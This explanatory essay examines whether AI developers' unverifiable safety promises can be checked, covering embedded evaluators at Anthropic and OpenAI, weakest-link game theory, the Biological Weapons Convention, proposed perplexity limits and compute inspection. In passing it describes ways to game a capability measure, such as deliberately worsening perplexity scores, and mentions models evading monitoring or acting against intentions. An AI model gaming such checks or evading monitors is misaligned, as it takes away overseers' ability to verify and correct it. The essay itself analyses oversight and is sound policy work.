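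Reputational damage is a less reliable penalty because it depends on what people can see. Anthropic explained its change of policy, and its critics responded with a public statement. If it had kept the old wording and quietly ignored it, the critics would have had nothing to cite until someone revealed the breach. A company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to break a promise secretly rather than change it openly, and a stronger reason to avoid precise promises altogether.

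### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their role would include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compared this to regulators placing supervisors among a bank's staff. Such evaluators could make a company's promises checkable, as employers' reports do for Danish wages.

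In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The new arrangements put the evaluators' staff inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behavior or inner workings of AI models.

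The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for METR come from Anthropic's announcement, as Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The terms for Apollo Research come from its own statements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for Transluce come from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
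|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
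| What the assessor may disclose anyway | Whether it considers the cuts justified | How the cuts affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read the parts the public can't.

METR's work at Anthropic gives the first indication of what such assessors can achieve. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks there from August 12, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but cut most of the evidence they had found most informative,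 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove anything from this report that was not already public, a much broader right than the October terms describe, possibly because the work had started before Anthropic announced those terms.

A committee of the British Parliament wrote to Anthropic about the cuts. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information because doing so could help rival developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less reason to mislead them.

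Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough for this. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. An assessor that depends on a company's permission has a reason to soften its criticism. However, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Other assessors may be under more financial pressure. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund such work.

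METR's publications are the better evidence on its independence. In its first review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the part about AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

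It would be hard to penalize Anthropic for that sentence, since its best estimate was below two. But the factor of two mattered. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders without access to the private version could not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold. METR's criticisms suggest it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, though it has not yet had to report anything that would seriously damage the company.

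OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive, but the assessors could publish their terms, which let critics check a promise against them within days. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, vowed to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have met its looser pledge in the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's more specific vow.

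The restrictions on talking to employees matter most for hidden promises. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

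Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. But when six employees told Fortune about the Superalignment team's missing computing power, the story came out faster than it would have through an assessor bound by such terms. The assessor would have had to find the records or get OpenAI to confirm the account before publishing it.

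The four assignments that OpenAI has announced concern whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would notice if they did not. None covers the security of its model weights or how it divides its computing power. Yet a promise about computing power may be one of the easier hidden promises to check. An assessor could compare the company's allocation records with its cloud providers' bills and publish only whether the safety team had received its share, without revealing the total. The company would first have to specify how the share is calculated and when it is due.

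## Limits that work only if every AI developer keeps them

Some proposed limits on AI work only if every developer keeps them. If six developers agree not to build a model above a certain capability until they know how to control it, and one builds it anyway, everyone is in danger, including the staff and customers of the five that kept the agreement. Most of the rules discussed so far, by contrast, do some good even if only some people keep them. Each Bavarian who pays the church tax, for example, adds to the parish's income whatever the neighbors do.

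A rule that works only if every party keeps it is a weakest-link rule. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the seawall. In a flood, the lowest stretch determines how much water gets in.

Suppose each of six developers has a 90% chance of keeping a limit, independently of the others. Average compliance would be 90%, which would be excellent for an honor code, but the chance that all six keep the limit would be about 53% (0.9⁶). Raising that chance to 90% would require each developer to be 98.3% reliable. Developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. If all six either kept the limit or abandoned it together, the chance that all keep it would be 90%, but any failure would involve all six.

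Few real limits fit the definition perfectly. Suppose each developer that crosses the line has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 47% if all six developers cross it, but 10% if only one does. The five that comply would then have prevented most of the danger, even though the limit failed. A limit also restrains only developers that can exceed it. If three of the six are a year behind, the other three matter most at first. If each of those three independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is about 73%.

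In experiments, large groups find this kind of cooperation very hard. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked players to choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if all chose 7, but a high choice cost more and was wasted if anyone else chose low. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice soon fell to 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

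### Two games that differ in one number

Whether a promise helps depends on what a developer would gain by breaking the limit while its rival keeps it. The table shows the payoffs to developer A in two standard games. The numbers are invented, and developer B faces the same choices and payoffs.

| What the developers do | A's payoff in an assurance game | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
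| Both keep the limit | 4 | 4 |
| A breaks it and B keeps it | 3 | 5 |
| Both break it | 2 | 2 |
| A keeps it and B breaks it | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will keep the limit with probability q, keeping it earns A an average of 4q, and breaking it earns 3q + 2(1 − q). Keeping it is better when q is above two-thirds. So if each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will keep the limit, both will break it, even though both would be better off if both kept it. A promise that raises each developer's estimate to 70% makes keeping the limit the better choice for both, without verification.

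The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this in 1990. A developer that plans to break the limit still prefers its rival to keep it, because it then earns 3 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest developer, so the rival should learn nothing from it. But *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross, found that players of a similar game almost never reached the better outcome without messages, but mostly did when both could announce their plans. The players had little money at stake, though, and companies are more used to announcing plans and later changing them.

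In the prisoner's dilemma, A earns more by breaking the limit whatever B does. Trust doesn't help, because A still earns more by breaking the limit when it is certain that B will keep it. A promise changes A's behavior only if breaking it lowers A's payoff. Suppose it lowers the payoff by 1.5, because employees would resign or because executives dislike lying. Breaking the limit alone is then worth 3.5 to A, and breaking it when B does too is worth 0.5. A now does best by doing whatever B does, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

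A small chance of detection can do the same. If the penalty for a breach were 15, a 10% chance of detection would make the expected penalty 1.5. That could be enough to make a promise worth keeping, provided each developer also expects its rivals to keep theirs.

The game AI developers are in is hard to identify because the payoffs depend on what they believe about the danger. A company that expects to lose control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) sees little gain in building one before its rivals, while a company that expects to keep control may see an enormous benefit in being first. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that careful developers do not fall behind, but a company could sincerely say that in either game. Evidence about how dangerous the models are could change developers' behavior as much as a promise would.

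### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the best-known test of an arms ban without inspections. It forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now has one.

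The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but outside scientists could not investigate there until the 1990s. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

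Much of what outsiders know about the program came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Biopreparat had perhaps 30,000 employees. At Grimes's lowest estimated leak rate, a secret shared by that many people would have a more than 80% chance of leaking within 15 years. That roughly matches what happened, although most of the employees knew only a small part of the secret.

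Mistrust may have helped sustain the program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a secret program too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991. If his superiors also believed there was an American program, the treaty failed partly because a promise alone did not convince them, as can happen in an assurance game. They may also simply have wanted the weapons.

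Elsewhere the treaty seems to have had some influence. France refused to sign because there was no verification, but it passed a law against biological weapons in 1972 and joined the treaty in 1984. The United States did not restart its program after Sverdlovsk, although it said publicly that it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. *Germs* (2001), by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, reports that when American agencies built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet in the 1990s to study the threat, officials argued over whether the treaty allowed it. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. But Iraq, which had signed the treaty, and South Africa, which had joined it, ran secret programs in the 1980s.

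None of this proves that the treaty caused the restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. Germs are slow and unreliable as weapons, they can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Many other countries probably never wanted biological weapons. Researchers cannot compare this history with one in which the treaty never existed, and any country whose violations remain secret still counts as compliant.

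The Biological Weapons Convention probably makes unverifiable limits on AI look more promising than they are. Most countries lost little by giving up germ weapons, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model loses customers, investors and perhaps its lead.

### A limit based on how well models predict text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen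 to a developer that broke it.

They favor perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. In general,

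perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain number. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. A model at that level is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

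Any checks would have to be fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a developer would cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate. An annual inspection might therefore reveal a breach long after the developer had built a much stronger model.

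OpenAI's published scores also can't serve as a common limit as they stand, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code and developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models predict the same passage with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59, so only the second would appear to break a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test texts.

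Deliberate manipulation is a harder problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such word in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. That is the worst possible score, although the model can do nearly everything its rivals can. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one. A company could also have good reasons to change its training method in a way that happens to worsen the score, and auditors might disagree about whether that counted as cheating.

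Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that developers could easily make the score worse without weakening the model.

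Another problem is that the score covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He suggests also tracking finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

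Even if developers honestly kept a limit on perplexity, it would slow progress rather than stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, these models improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit led those companies to put all their effort into other methods.

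### What the United States and China said about human control

Governments face the same problem with less information about one another. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

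The most specific promise came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that both leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the promise that superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account of the meeting was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

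The promise is vague as well as unverifiable. An officer who has ten seconds to approve 50 targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Even with a precise definition, a foreign inspector might watch officers approve every strike in an exercise and still not know whether the software would require approval in a war, since an update could remove that step overnight.

A promise to keep officers in charge of weapons has a better chance of being kept than a limit on capability, because leaders generally want to decide for themselves whether their forces start a war. The promise also has some benefit even if only one country keeps it. If China keeps officers in charge of its weapons, the risk of an accidental Chinese attack falls even if the United States does nothing. But if one side's machines can fire before the other side's officers have read the warning, the slower side may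 drop the rule because it suspects the faster side already has.

### What inspectors could check

Large-scale AI development leaves more physical traces than most hidden conduct. It needs advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that draw a lot of power. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that authorities can track large training runs by their chip and energy use, and that governments have built their AI laws largely on the assumption that more pretraining makes models more capable.

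Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors might use those traces. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the records explained the snapshots. They would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could assemble a secret supply.

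Such a system would find a large forbidden run more easily than a small one. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. In a country with a million chips, inspectors who sampled 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. A run a tenth as large would need 2,900 chips, and the inspectors would have to sample about 1,000 for the same chance. With cooling included, those 2,900 chips might draw 4 megawatts, roughly as much as 3,000 American homes, but that load is easy to hide in a large data center. If the developer used smuggled chips that were on nobody's list, the inspectors would find nothing however many they sampled.

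Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology publication Synced (机器之心). A rule that covered only training runs above that size would have missed these models, including some that advanced the state of the art. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that some training methods yield more capability than others for the same computing power, and that training models to reason probably yields more than other methods do.

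The table summarizes what inspectors could and could not establish if developers or governments let them in.

| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales and the contents of data centers | Smuggled chips and old stockpiles |
| Large training runs | Power use, chip snapshots and training records | Small runs among permitted work |
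| The perplexity of a new model | The model's score on secret test texts | Models nobody shows them, and deliberately worsened scores |
| Reinforcement learning | Total computing power and its declared use | Training that resembles ordinary use of a model |
| Better training methods | Research records and interviews with staff | Ideas that researchers never write down |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that governments can check one another's compliance. They describe six largely independent ways to do so, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programs. If six fully independent methods each had only a 30% chance of catching a breach, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it (1 − 0.7⁶). But they stress that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly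 test many of these devices. The methods are also aimed at work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

Biological weapons inspections ran into a similar difficulty because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, just as the same chips can train a permitted or a forbidden model. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies. AI companies have similar secrets, and the assessors embedded in them already work under limits on what they may publish.

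### Whether to agree before anyone can check

Larsen and colleagues favor a limit on perplexity despite their criticisms, as long as a reasonable third party judges whether companies keep it. They think outsiders would probably notice gross manipulation, and that companies could tighten the standard later. They also value the delay because it gives researchers more time to work on safety.

The exchange of scores in November and December is modest evidence for this view. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors where the company stood. Anthropic published its own scores 12 days later, including those of three unreleased models. Aumann's objection applies less to such a step than to a promise, because a company that gives away useful information loses something whether or not its rivals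 respond. Outsiders can't confirm either company's figures yet, but an auditor could compare them with internal records later.

Developers that comply with a limit fall behind those that don't. If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, a developer that obeyed a limit on perplexity for a year would make about half a year's progress, and a rival that secretly ignored it would end the year about six months ahead. Larsen and colleagues describe a further danger, which they call overhang. While the limit was in force, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them. A developer that then broke the limit could apply them all at once and might return to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit.

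A government that believes every developer is complying may also put less effort into defending against a model that breaks the limit. This risk is smaller when everyone knows the agreement is unverified than when officials present it as a solution. The harm from misplaced trust also depends on what the parties give up. A government that keeps officers in charge of its weapons still has the weapons if a rival cheats, but a company that stays below a capability limit may fall permanently behind a rival that does not. An unverified limit of a few months is therefore much easier to justify than one of several years.

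Arms control gives mixed evidence on whether an unverifiable agreement leads to a verifiable one. The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and a chemical weapons treaty with inspections opened for signature in 1993. Its inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, although Syria used such weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention itself still had no inspectors fifty years after it took effect.
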